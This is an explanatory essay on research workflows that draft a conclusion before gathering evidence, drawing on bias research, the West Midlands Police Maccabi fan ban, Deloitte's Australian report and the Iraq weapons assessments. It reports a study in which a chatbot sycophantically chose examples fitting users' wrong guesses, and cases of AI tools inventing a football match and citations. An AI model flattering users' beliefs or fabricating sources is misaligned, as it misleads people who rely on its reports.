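# Human-AI research workflows that avoid searching for evidence to fit a drafted conclusion

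## What is a conclusion-first workflow, and why does the order of work matter?

In a conclusion-first workflow, someone writes a report's conclusion before anyone has gathered the sources it will cite. People wrote memos this way long before computers, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the habit far easier to fall into because they can produce a finished-looking answer in seconds and leave the references for later. In evidence-first drafting, people or models gather and record the evidence, and only then write a draft from that record. The two workflows can produce documents that look alike, but they differ in whether anything the writer found could still have changed the conclusion.

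In a hypothetical case, a county health department has spent two years sending nurses to visit older people with heart failure at home, and a councillor asks whether the visits cut hospital admissions. An analyst, short of time, gives a model the county's figures, which show that admissions among the visited patients fell by 15 per cent. The model drafts a memo that opens with "The programme cut admissions by 15 per cent." The department expects references, so the analyst searches for "home visits reduce hospital admissions", picks four studies that report reductions and attaches them. The head of department opens two of them, confirms that they exist and report reductions, and signs the memo.

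Suppose that admissions for heart failure fell by about as much in neighbouring counties that had no visits, because hospitals across the region had started treating milder cases in day clinics. The memo's conclusion is then wrong. Every reference in it is accurate, but neither of the two people who worked on it did anything that could have exposed the mistake.

Organisations put people into such a workflow to catch wrong conclusions. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. A county memo may well fall outside that class, but the aim is the same. The analyst and the head of department instead supplied references and checked them. Checking a reference can establish that a study exists and reports a reduction,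 but not that this county's visits caused this county's fall. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), the Georgetown University research centre CSET concluded from three case studies that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent all accidents or errors, and the memo illustrates one reason.

### Where bias enters

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. In his review *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) contrasted weighing evidence to reach a conclusion with building a case for a conclusion already drawn. Lawyers build such cases on purpose, but psychologists mostly reserve the term "confirmation bias" for people who do it without noticing. Nickerson reviewed evidence that people do this even for claims in which they have no stake, so the analyst may do it even without caring whether the visits worked.

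The bias can enter the memo through the choice of search terms. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how people look things up. In one, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated what they believed, and wrote the search term they would use. The terms tended to match the beliefs (a correlation of 0.34), yet only 8 per cent of people said they had meant to confirm their belief. Other studies assigned search terms at random, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and people's opinions after the search differed in the direction of the term they had typed. Answers from ChatGPT had a similar effect to Google results.

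The slant in any one person's searches was modest. On six topics that Leung and Urminsky chose, the correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.24, and most search terms leaned neither way. But the analyst's draft supplied a search term, including the verb, so the analyst didn't have to compose one from a vague belief. That probably makes the slant stronger, though Leung and Urminsky did not study searches that start from a model's sentence.

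The bias can also affect how an analyst interprets evidence. Suppose the search also turns up a trial in which visits made no difference. The analyst might set it aside because it took place abroad, despite having kept a favourable study from the same country. Nickerson describes research by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they favoured the theory it bore on.

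A less obvious mistake is to ignore the alternative hypothesis. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable it is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio near 1 does little to settle the question. One would expect the 15 per cent fall if the visits worked, but also if the day clinics caused it. Nickerson cites several experiments in which people considered only how probable the evidence was if the hypothesis was true.

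Kuhn's participants later tended to remember the evidence as fitting their theories better than it did. When the councillor calls a month later, the analyst may remember the four studies in favour but forget the trial abroad.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* follows a common division into errors of commission, where a person follows a questionable output, and errors of omission, where a person fails to notice or act on a fault. The analyst makes an error of commission by keeping the word "cut" when the figures show only that admissions fell. The head of department makes an error of omission by not noticing that the draft never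 mentions other counties.

Anchoring occurs when the first answer or piece of evidence people see pulls their final judgement towards it. An analyst working from scratch might have estimated the effect of the visits at 3 per cent. After reading "15 per cent", the same analyst might cautiously revise it to 10. The BehavioralEconomics.com entry *Confirmation bias*, drawing on Nickerson, links anchoring to confirmation bias through people's reliance on information they meet early in a process.

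Slant can enter even before the draft. If the councillor asks "by how much did the visits cut admissions?", the wording presupposes that they did. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that because a model generates the text most likely to follow from the prompt, it will tend to build on such a premise, and later turns will build on earlier ones. Du reasons from how the systems work and does not provide measurements.

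An experiment with no policy content provides some more direct evidence that order matters. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) briefly showed people two patches of dots and asked which held more. People chose, rated their confidence, and then had four seconds to look freely between the patches before choosing again. Although the task calls for equal attention to both patches, people looked longer at the one they had already picked, more so when they were confident. The more time they spent on it relative to the other patch, the less likely they were to change their minds.

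In a second experiment, Kaanders and colleagues added a condition in which the researchers controlled how long participants saw each patch, sometimes showing one for three times as long as the other. In that condition, the imbalance in viewing time no longer predicted whether people kept their first choice. This suggests that it matters whether people control their own search after making a first choice. The samples were small (28 people and 18), and judging dots is very different from reading documents. Second choices were also more accurate than first ones overall, so the extra viewing still helped somewhat.

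### Wason's task and positive testing

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the classic demonstration of one-sided testing. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set he told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than the rules 2, 4, 6 brings to mind.

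Six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, most often some version of "goes up in twos", and one announced nothing. A 19-year-old tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, heard "yes" each time, and announced that one adds two to any starting number. She couldn't have discovered her mistake from these tests, because every series that goes up in twos also goes up. She reached the right rule at her fifth announcement, after 17 minutes. The six students who were right the first time had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for those whose first rule was wrong, and many of the six students' sets broke the pattern they had in mind.

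In 16 of 31 cases, after Wason rejected a student's rule, the next set the student tried still fitted it. Three students kept announcing the same rule in different words. An analyst who hears that a memo overstates its case can similarly change "cut" to "contributed to a reduction in" and search no further. The students at least had an experimenter to correct them, whereas "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", as Wason wrote.

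Many psychologists concluded from Wason's task that people seek confirmation and ought to seek refutation. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that this conflates avoiding bad news with using a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a "yes". The students were using a positive test strategy. Someone who tries 8 10 12 to test "goes up in twos" would learn from a "no" that the guess was wrong. In Wason's task a "no" could never come, because he had picked a rule broad enough to include the likely guesses. Had his rule been narrower than the guess, say "consecutive even numbers", only a positive test such as 1 3 5 could have exposed the error. Any set that doesn't go up in twos would have broken both rules, so the resulting "no" would have looked like support for the guess.

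Positive tests are also often more likely to reveal an error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 heart patients will return to hospital within a month, and a nurse's rule of thumb flags 100 patients, 64 of them correctly. The rule wrongly flags 36 patients and misses another 36. Following up a flagged patient (a positive test) therefore has a 36 per cent chance of revealing a mistake, compared with 4 per cent (36 in 900) for an unflagged patient (a negative test). In general, if the hypothesis covers the same share *p* of cases as the truth does, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as a negative test to reveal an error, so positive tests find more errors whenever *p* is below one half.

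Klayman and Ha argued that most real questions concern such minority phenomena, which would explain why the habit persists. The habit's usefulness still depends on whether the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases, and on which kind of mistake does more harm. With a dangerous infectious disease, missed cases matter most, so it makes sense to examine people who tested negative.

Positive testing can't expose the mistake in the memo, which says that admissions fell where nurses visited, when in fact they fell everywhere. The analyst could check one visited district after another and find that admissions fell in each. Only a district without visits can show that the fall wasn't limited to visited districts.

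People can fall into this trap even when a chatbot chooses the tests for them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people the same opening numbers with a different rule (all three must be even). Over three rounds, people stated their guess and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the next set of numbers. With the chatbot in its default state, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent when it ignored the guesses and used a prepared list of random even numbers. Confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100 in the default group and fell by 57 in the random group.

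In Batista and Griffiths's explanation, the person need not be biased. Even someone who reasons flawlessly will become more confident in a wrong guess if the chatbot picks examples to fit it and the person treats them as an independent sample. They concede that the puzzle is abstract and the stakes are low. But the puzzle has the same structure as the memo, where the conclusion determined which evidence the reader would see.

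### Hypotheses, conclusions and one-sided searches

It is fine to start with a hypothesis, and research can hardly begin without one. The analyst uses the guess that the visits cut admissions to decide which figures to request. Wason's successful students had guesses too, and they tried sets of numbers that might prove those guesses wrong.

Writing a conclusion down early is riskier, though still not a mistake in itself. Nickerson interprets the experiments as showing that once people take a position, their main purpose becomes defending it, however even-handed they were before. But a written conclusion is specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, "The programme cut admissions by 15 per cent" implies that similar patients without visits were admitted more often, which anyone can check.

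The error is searching only for support. If an analyst looks for studies that found a reduction and discards the rest, the search tests nothing, because no result could have counted against the memo. Pulling the figures for every visited district and reporting them whatever they show would be a positive test, though perhaps a weak one. Lawyers openly search for one-sided evidence, and courts can accept this because opposing counsel does the same for the other side. Nobody is looking for evidence against the memo, and the councillor will assume its four references are the result of an inquiry. The analyst could have left the model's draft without references for the afternoon and spent the time on the neighbouring counties' admissions.

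## What has gone wrong in real cases?

In the best-documented recent case, West Midlands Police recommended that no fans of the Israeli football team Maccabi Tel Aviv attend its match against Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and other bodies advise on safety at sports grounds, accepted the recommendation on 16 October. For a further meeting on 24 October, the police set out their evidence in a long written report. Several of its claims about the Maccabi fans were exaggerated or false.

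Two inquiries have reconstructed what happened. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, sent the Home Secretary his preliminary views in January 2026, after his team had gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. His letter, in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), covers the police evidence in the most detail. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) in February.

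### How the police built their case

Cooke found that the police's early plans reflected a genuine wish to accommodate the away fans rather than ban them. But the police had reason to worry about the match, because in early September they received intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before it.

On 1 October an officer held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, where there had been serious disorder. After the call and after reading official Dutch reports, the force came to oppose admitting away fans. Nobody recorded the call. According to a letter from the chief constable to the committee (Guildford, 2026), the officer wrote up his handwritten notes in an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. Inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders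 had said.

The silver commander, the officer in charge of the tactical plan, briefed the safety group in person on 7 October. Cooke judged that this briefing was not materially inaccurate. Two days later the group's chair wrote to ask for a "slightly more clear rationale", because the idea of excluding away fans had been challenged. The gold commander, who set the overall strategy, replied on 10 October in a letter that already contained some of the inaccurate statements. For example, it described Maccabi fans "setting fire to Palestinian flags" in Amsterdam, but inspectors learned of only one report that one person had tried to burn one flag.

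By then the force had a preferred outcome, and someone had asked it for better reasons. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group again on 16 October, and the group decided on the ban. But Cooke points out that the gold and silver commanders would still have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

The Prime Minister called the ban the wrong decision that same day. Amid the public criticism, the chair asked the police for a written report of the information and intelligence behind their assessment, so that the group could undertake "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report contained much more material than the oral briefings. The group upheld the ban. Cooke later picked out eight inaccuracies in the report.

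| Police report of 24 October | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers. | Dutch commanders said 1,200. The force's own records said about 2,000. |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river. | Dutch police knew of one person in a canal: a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. |
| A group of 500–600 fans tore down Palestinian flags. | Dutch police said that one flag had been pulled down. Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags. |
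| The same group seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | One official report mentions an assault on one driver. People also attacked and damaged other taxis. |
| The same group apparently targeted Muslim communities. | Some fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians. Dutch police reported no significant disorder outside the city centre, and Muslim residential areas are generally elsewhere. |
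| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries. | One officer suffered hearing loss. |
| More than 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli army. | The police had run several sources together and wrongly stated the result as fact. |
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023. | No such match took place. |

Seven of the eight inaccuracies make the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse. Ordinary carelessness would probably have produced at least a few that lean the other way. Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies, so the count is suggestive at best. Still, the claim about the river is hard to explain as a mistake about scale, because it described the one known victim's side as the attackers. The force had also assessed official Dutch reports that gave the correct version. Someone comparing the draft with the force's files could have caught the error without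 calling Amsterdam again.

The police put the number of Dutch officers at 2,000 in the letter of 10 October and at 5,000 in the report two weeks later. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers on the call, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The chief constable later described the figure to MPs as a "professional assumption". The Home Affairs Committee criticised the safety group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. In the MPs' view, this gave the police an opportunity to "further harden their evidence".

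The chief constable stood by his officer's account of the call and suggested to MPs that politicians had pressured the Dutch police to change their account. The MPs compared the Dutch police's account with two documents that predate the dispute in Britain, a November 2024 letter from Amsterdam's mayor and a May 2025 report by a Dutch inspectorate. All three describe some initial disorder by Maccabi fans, followed by a violent and antisemitic response from some local people.

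The British report does have one point in its favour, which is that it drew on several sources and was never meant to be only a record of the call. The JC relayed an interview in which an Amsterdam police spokesman told the *Sunday Times* that many of the British claims were untrue, and that his force did not recognise the description of the fans as highly organised, skilled fighters. But a claim the Dutch police didn't recognise could have come from another source, so their denial does not by itself show that the British police invented it.

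Even accurate evidence could mislead. West Midlands Police gave significant weight to a remark by Dutch police that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed the remark to the Home Affairs Committee, but explained that they had meant the confrontation between fans and locals, not only the fans' behaviour. A commander might well say this whichever side had caused most of the trouble. In likelihood-ratio terms, the remark was therefore poor evidence about who was to blame, though it was good evidence that the night had gone badly.

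More informative evidence was available, but the force appears not to have sought it from police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It also did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban, although a representative of a national Jewish security charity had warned that he did not speak for local people. The MPs concluded that this limited the force's access to information that might have challenged its view of the fans.

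The ban may still have been right. Both inquiries accepted that the match was high-risk, and the police had intelligence about threats from people in Birmingham, which might have been a reason to keep the away fans out for their own safety. But the police put most of the emphasis on the danger from the fans.

### Where AI came in

A model wrote the conclusion of the county memo and a person found the references, while in Birmingham people reached the conclusion and AI supplied some of the evidence. It is less clear whether anyone used AI to look for support.

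The match against West Ham came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that an intelligence manager had used to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK. Guildford dates the search to 5 September, about a month before the force recommended a ban. The manager emailed the result to the silver commander that day, the commander noted it in his plan, and the manager repeated it at a planning meeting on 17 September. It then went into the report for the safety group. The search was a routine factual query, and nobody checked the answer against a list of fixtures for almost seven weeks.

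The false match ended up in a document justifying the ban, but nobody had gone looking for it for that purpose. Some coverage made that sequence seem tidier than it was. For example, Jacques (2026) opened *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* by attributing to the inspectorate the view that false intelligence from AI "was used to justify" the ban.

The published evidence doesn't show whether the AI-generated claims about Amsterdam came from a search for support. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder there came from a Copilot query, and it reported that some of the information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. It did not give the date or wording of the query. If someone ran it after the chair asked for a clearer rationale, AI was probably part of a search for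 support. If someone ran it in early September, the police were reusing background research that they had never verified.

The force also struggled to establish where its claim had come from. On 1 December the chief constable told MPs that the reference to the West Ham match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he attributed it to a Google search and said that the force did not use AI. Three days later he learned that it had come from Copilot, and he apologised. The MPs accepted that he had not intentionally misled them, but criticised his lack of curiosity. If the source had been noted beside the sentence, he could have given MPs the correct answer on 1 December, more than five weeks earlier.

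### How strong was the finding of bias?

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias "played a part" in how the force reached its recommendation and how strongly it presented it. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation, and he attributed the imbalance in the force's later communications to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion. The inspectorate's definition of confirmation bias, as Jacques gives it, covers how people interpret new information but not how they choose where to look.

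The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, went further when she presented the findings to Parliament on the day she received them. She told MPs that the force "sought only evidence to support their desired position" (Hansard, 2026). As an example, she said that it had spoken to the Dutch police but not to those in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, where Maccabi's more recent matches had been more peaceful.

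Her summary fits the later documents better than the earlier ones. When the officer called Amsterdam, the force was still planning for away fans to attend, and police usually consult forces that have dealt with a visiting club's supporters. The call led the force to change its position, so the officer can hardly have made it to find support for the new one. The force's failure to call anyone else afterwards is stronger evidence for her summary. The Home Affairs Committee came close to the Home Secretary's view when it concluded that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban", but it also admitted that it could not pinpoint why the inaccurate account had taken hold.

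Whether any individual did wrong was still undecided at the latest available update. On 26 August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it had notified the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff that it was investigating their conduct. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and it stressed that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

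### Replacement references in a Deloitte report

A case from Australia is closer to the county memo, because readers can compare the report before and after its authors replaced the references. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of its system for penalising jobseekers who missed their obligations. The consultancy Deloitte had written the review for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

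Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay part of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that it had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it did not publicly blame the tool for the false references. Deloitte removed the invented material and added real sources but left the recommendations unchanged. It maintained that the changes did not affect the report's substance.

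Rudge drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He told *Guardian Australia* that the firm had sometimes replaced one false reference with several new ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular evidence. If a claim came from a source that turned out not to exist, one would expect the claim to change or disappear, but the firm kept it and found new sources.

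At least part of this may have an innocent explanation. Deloitte's team had examined the system itself, and its main findings may have come from that work, with the academic literature added as background. If so, replacing the references needn't alter the findings. Rudge himself hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, since its conclusions agreed with other evidence. But if the findings did come from the team's own work, the references did not show readers that. It is also unclear whether anyone would have changed a recommendation if the replacement sources had contradicted it.

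False references are easy to discover, and models produce them often enough that checking whether a source exists is an obvious precaution. Rudge would have had much less to notice if the original citations had been real but just as unconnected to the findings.

### Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war

The same pattern of reasoning can do great harm without AI. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, partly because of such assessments, and searchers later found no stockpiles. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

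Analysts had reasonably assumed that Iraq still had such weapons, because it had possessed them before the 1991 Gulf War and had hidden parts of its programmes from inspectors. But according to the commission, this assumption became so strong that analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. They could explain an absence of evidence as successful concealment, so very little could have changed their minds.

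When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, had already objected that the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets, and the commission concluded that they were indeed for rockets. Iraq would have wanted tubes for either purpose, so telling the two explanations apart required looking at the details of the tubes, not just the purchase.

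For their claims about biological weapons, the agencies relied heavily on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories. German intelligence was handling him, and American officers didn't get to question him properly before the war. He had made up his account. As with the call to Amsterdam, people far from the original source treated an account they could not examine as more reliable than it was.

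In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had placed more weight on the intelligence about Iraq than it could bear. Butler's committee was also surprised that officials had not re-evaluated that intelligence in early 2003, when United Nations inspectors were back in Iraq and finding little. The inspectors' results were counter-evidence that officials had not needed to search for.

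Butler found no deliberate distortion in the British assessments, and the American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements. The agencies had also gathered much of their evidence before they drafted the assessments, which suggests that evidence-first drafting will not solve the problem alone. A belief held for a decade can steer how people collect and read evidence just as a drafted conclusion can, and it is harder to spot because nobody has written it down. In the years after Iraq, American agencies encouraged analysts to use structured techniques such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they rate each item of evidence against several explanations.

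### Which checks were missing?

West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating material that might have caught the errors, but some of the information in the report of 24 October never passed through it. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke thought the recommendation also needed more challenge inside the force. Outside the force, the safety group could have read the public accounts of what had happened in Amsterdam.

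The inspectorate's full report, published in September 2026, added recommendations on AI. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), chief constables should put robust quality checks around intelligence products made with AI. New guidance should tell members of safety groups to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output. These rules would probably have caught the error about the West Ham match, but they would do less about the other errors if they applied only to text labelled as AI-generated. The claim about the river needed checking regardless of whether it came from Copilot, a misheard call or an officer's memory.

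At Deloitte, nobody seems to have opened every reference before publication. Doing so would have exposed the fabrications, but a reviewer would also have needed to ask which finding each source had informed. In the Iraq case, the agencies had specialists who disagreed, a source they could have tried harder to vet, and new results from inspectors, but they had no point at which any of these would force them to reopen the main judgement.

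Cases like these cannot show how common the problem is. They came to light because a ban caused a political row, an academic recognised false citations, and a war exposed the truth about the weapons. The county memo, with its four genuine studies, would not attract that kind of attention. The inquiries also do not show how many police reports drew on Copilot without harm, or how often a one-sided search ended in a correct conclusion.

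The investigators also knew how each case had ended before they opened the files. This hindsight makes warnings easier to recognise and may make the path to the error look more direct than it was. They had no comparison group, because nobody can rerun October 2025 with the police writing down their evidence before choosing an option. The inquiries can therefore show that the errors followed the preference for a ban, but not how many the preference caused. To estimate how often such errors occur, researchers would have to trace each claim in a random sample of ordinary briefings back to its source, including briefings that nobody has complained about.

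## How much do sources found afterwards prove?

The analyst in the county memo searched for studies that found a reduction and attached four. How far those references should persuade anyone depends on how easily the analyst could have found them if the visits had achieved nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

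odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Someone starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50 per cent) that a claim is true. They then see evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio of 4 gives 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

### Two ways to find two documents

Suppose twenty independent documents bear on a claim. Each has a 0.6 probability of appearing to support the claim if it is true and a 0.2 probability if it is false. Someone draws two at random, and both appear to support the claim. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false. The ratio is 9, which raises a prior probability of 50 per cent to 90 per cent.

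Someone else needs two references for a finished sentence and reads until they find two supporting documents. If the claim is true, this search almost always succeeds. If the claim is false, the search fails only when at most one of the twenty documents supports it, and the probability of that is 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 7 per cent. So the search succeeds about 93 per cent of the time even for a false claim. The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, which moves even odds to only about 52 per cent, but the footnotes don't show that the references were found this way.

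Suppose that a model wrote the sentence, and that 80 per cent of its claims on such matters are true. A reader who mistakes the footnotes for a random sample will become 97 per cent confident in the claim. The right figure is 81 per cent, so the footnotes add only one percentage point to the confidence the draft alone would justify.

A longer list of references is stronger evidence for a claim only if supporting documents are hard to find. The table gives likelihood ratios for a random draw in which every document supports the claim and for searchers who stop once they have enough support.

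| Supporting documents cited | Random draw | Search among 20 | Search among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 30 | 1.00 |

Eight references from a pool of 20 are real evidence for a claim, because a searcher would seldom find that many if the claim were false. In a pool of 100, a searcher would nearly always find eight, even for a false claim. AI tools make it easy to search large pools, which probably makes the typical list of references weaker evidence. Choosing among statistical tests causes the same problem. According to *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), someone choosing among *N* results will find at least one false positive with probability 1 − (1 − *α*)ᴺ, where *α* is the probability that any one result is a false positive. With 20 results and the usual 5 per cent threshold, that probability is 64 per cent.

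A full count of the twenty documents is far more informative. Each supporting document multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each of the others by 0.4/0.8 = ½. If 12 of the 20 support the claim, the ratio is 3¹²/2⁸, or about 2,076 to 1 in its favour. If only 5 do, it is about 135 to 1 against, though the searcher could have printed the same two footnotes in either case.

In practice nobody knows the true rates that the 0.6 and 0.2 stand for, so no one should take a figure like 2,076 literally. The gap between the two searches is more robust. If documents supported false claims only half as often, two random documents would have a ratio of 36, while two from the searcher would still have a ratio of only 1.6.

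### Does it matter when the searcher stops?

"Read until two documents support the claim" is a stopping rule. It does no harm here if the searcher also reports the documents that did not support the claim. If the second supporting document is the fifth one read, the ratio is 3² × (½)³, or 1.125. If it is the sixth, the ratio falls to 0.56, and the documents together count slightly against the claim. Each ratio would be the same if the searcher had planned from the start to read exactly that many documents.

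The stopping rule drops out because the decision to stop depends only on what the searcher has read and, given that reading, is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the general principle to work published by the statistician Barnard in the late 1940s. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out exceptions in which the rule depends on the truth in some other way. For example, if a colleague who had seen the neighbouring counties' figures told the analyst to stop looking, that instruction would itself be evidence.

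Many statisticians reject the principle. The blog post *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) gives their objection, which is that a persistent experimenter is more likely to find an impressive result where there is no real effect. Standard significance tests take this into account. Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets 3 heads. If they had planned 12 tosses, a fair coin would give 3 or fewer heads 7.3 per cent of the time. If they had planned to stop at the third head, a fair coin would need 12 or more tosses 3.3 per cent of the time.

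The dispute is about people who report all their data. Even on the Bayesian view, they can gain only so much by persisting, because the probability of ever reaching a ratio of 9 in favor of a false claim is at most one in nine, however long they continue. This limit doesn't apply to a searcher who reports only the supporting documents.

### Lenient readers and copied sources

Someone who hopes for support may count a vague document as supporting. Suppose this raises the chance that a document counts as supporting a false conclusion from 0.2 to 0.35, while the chance for a true conclusion stays at 0.6. Two randomly chosen supporting documents then favor the conclusion by only about 2.9 to 1 (0.36/0.1225), and a full count of 12 out of 20 favors it by about 13 to 1 instead of 2,076 to 1. Leniency would probably raise the 0.6 a little too, which would make the loss somewhat smaller.

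Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the documents are independent. A second document that merely repeats the first would agree with it whether or not the claim was true, so the pair has a ratio of 3, not 9. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the second is a copy, the ratio is 4. In Birmingham, for example, every police mention of the match that never took place came from one Copilot answer.

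Copies can reverse the result even when every document is counted. Suppose the 12 supporting documents are all reprints of three studies, while the other eight are independent. That leaves three studies for the claim and eight against, and the ratio changes from 2,076 to 1 in favour to about 9 to 1 against.

Documents may also be missing from the pool before anyone searches it, and even a perfect record of the search would not show this. If half of the unsupportive studies are never published, two supporting studies drawn at random from the published ones have a ratio of about 5.

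### Yudkowsky's "bottom line"

In *The Bottom Line*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) makes a more general argument against writing the conclusion first. In his example, one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and signs such as a blue stamp make it more or less likely that a given box holds it. A "clever arguer" works for whichever owner bids more. The owner of box B hires the arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond and then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs for both boxes and only then writes down a probability.

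The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different. The arguer would have written the same conclusion regardless, so that conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. Yudkowsky argues that once the arguer has written it, no argument added afterwards can change how often conclusions chosen this way turn out to be true.

So the memo's conclusion was as reliable as the process that produced it, a model's reading of one county's figures. But Yudkowsky's arguer never abandons his conclusion. If writers drop claims they can't find support for, the claims that survive will be true somewhat more often. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) makes a similar objection, that it's often hard to make a convincing case for something false. The table shows this effect, although it is tiny for two references.

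The signs are still evidence, even when a salesman picks them. Yudkowsky took this up a day later in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, using a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth came up heads. Yudkowsky notes that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. It is 89 per cent if the speaker picked those three tosses in advance, 59 per cent if the speaker would have reported any three heads, and 6 per cent if those were the only heads.

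Yudkowsky also warns against using the argument to dismiss cases one dislikes. If a clever arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime.

### Can readers correct for selection?

Economists have studied this problem in models where people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether a decision maker needs competing parties to bring out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, knows the relevant variables well and understands what the parties want. Without that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough.

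A sophisticated reader can do well by assuming that any document the writer doesn't cite fails to support the claim. Suppose the reader knows that the writer has read all twenty documents and would cite every supporting one. If the writer cites only two, the other eighteen did not support the claim, and the odds against it are about 29,000 to 1. A writer with three supporting documents therefore has every reason to cite all three. Economists use the term unravelling for this process, in which leaving out evidence selectively stops working.

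Selective reporting can mislead readers who don't know how much evidence the writer had. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) shows that a writer with a large dataset can drop unfavourable items until the rest look like a complete and honest sample. If only 6 of 30 documents support a claim, a writer who reports those 6 and just 4 of the others appears to have found support in 6 out of 10, which is what one would expect if the claim were true. Taken at face value, the 10 reported documents favour the claim by about 46 to 1, whereas all 30 count against it by about 23,000 to 1. Honest writers with little data also lose in Gao's model, because readers suspect them of selective reporting too.

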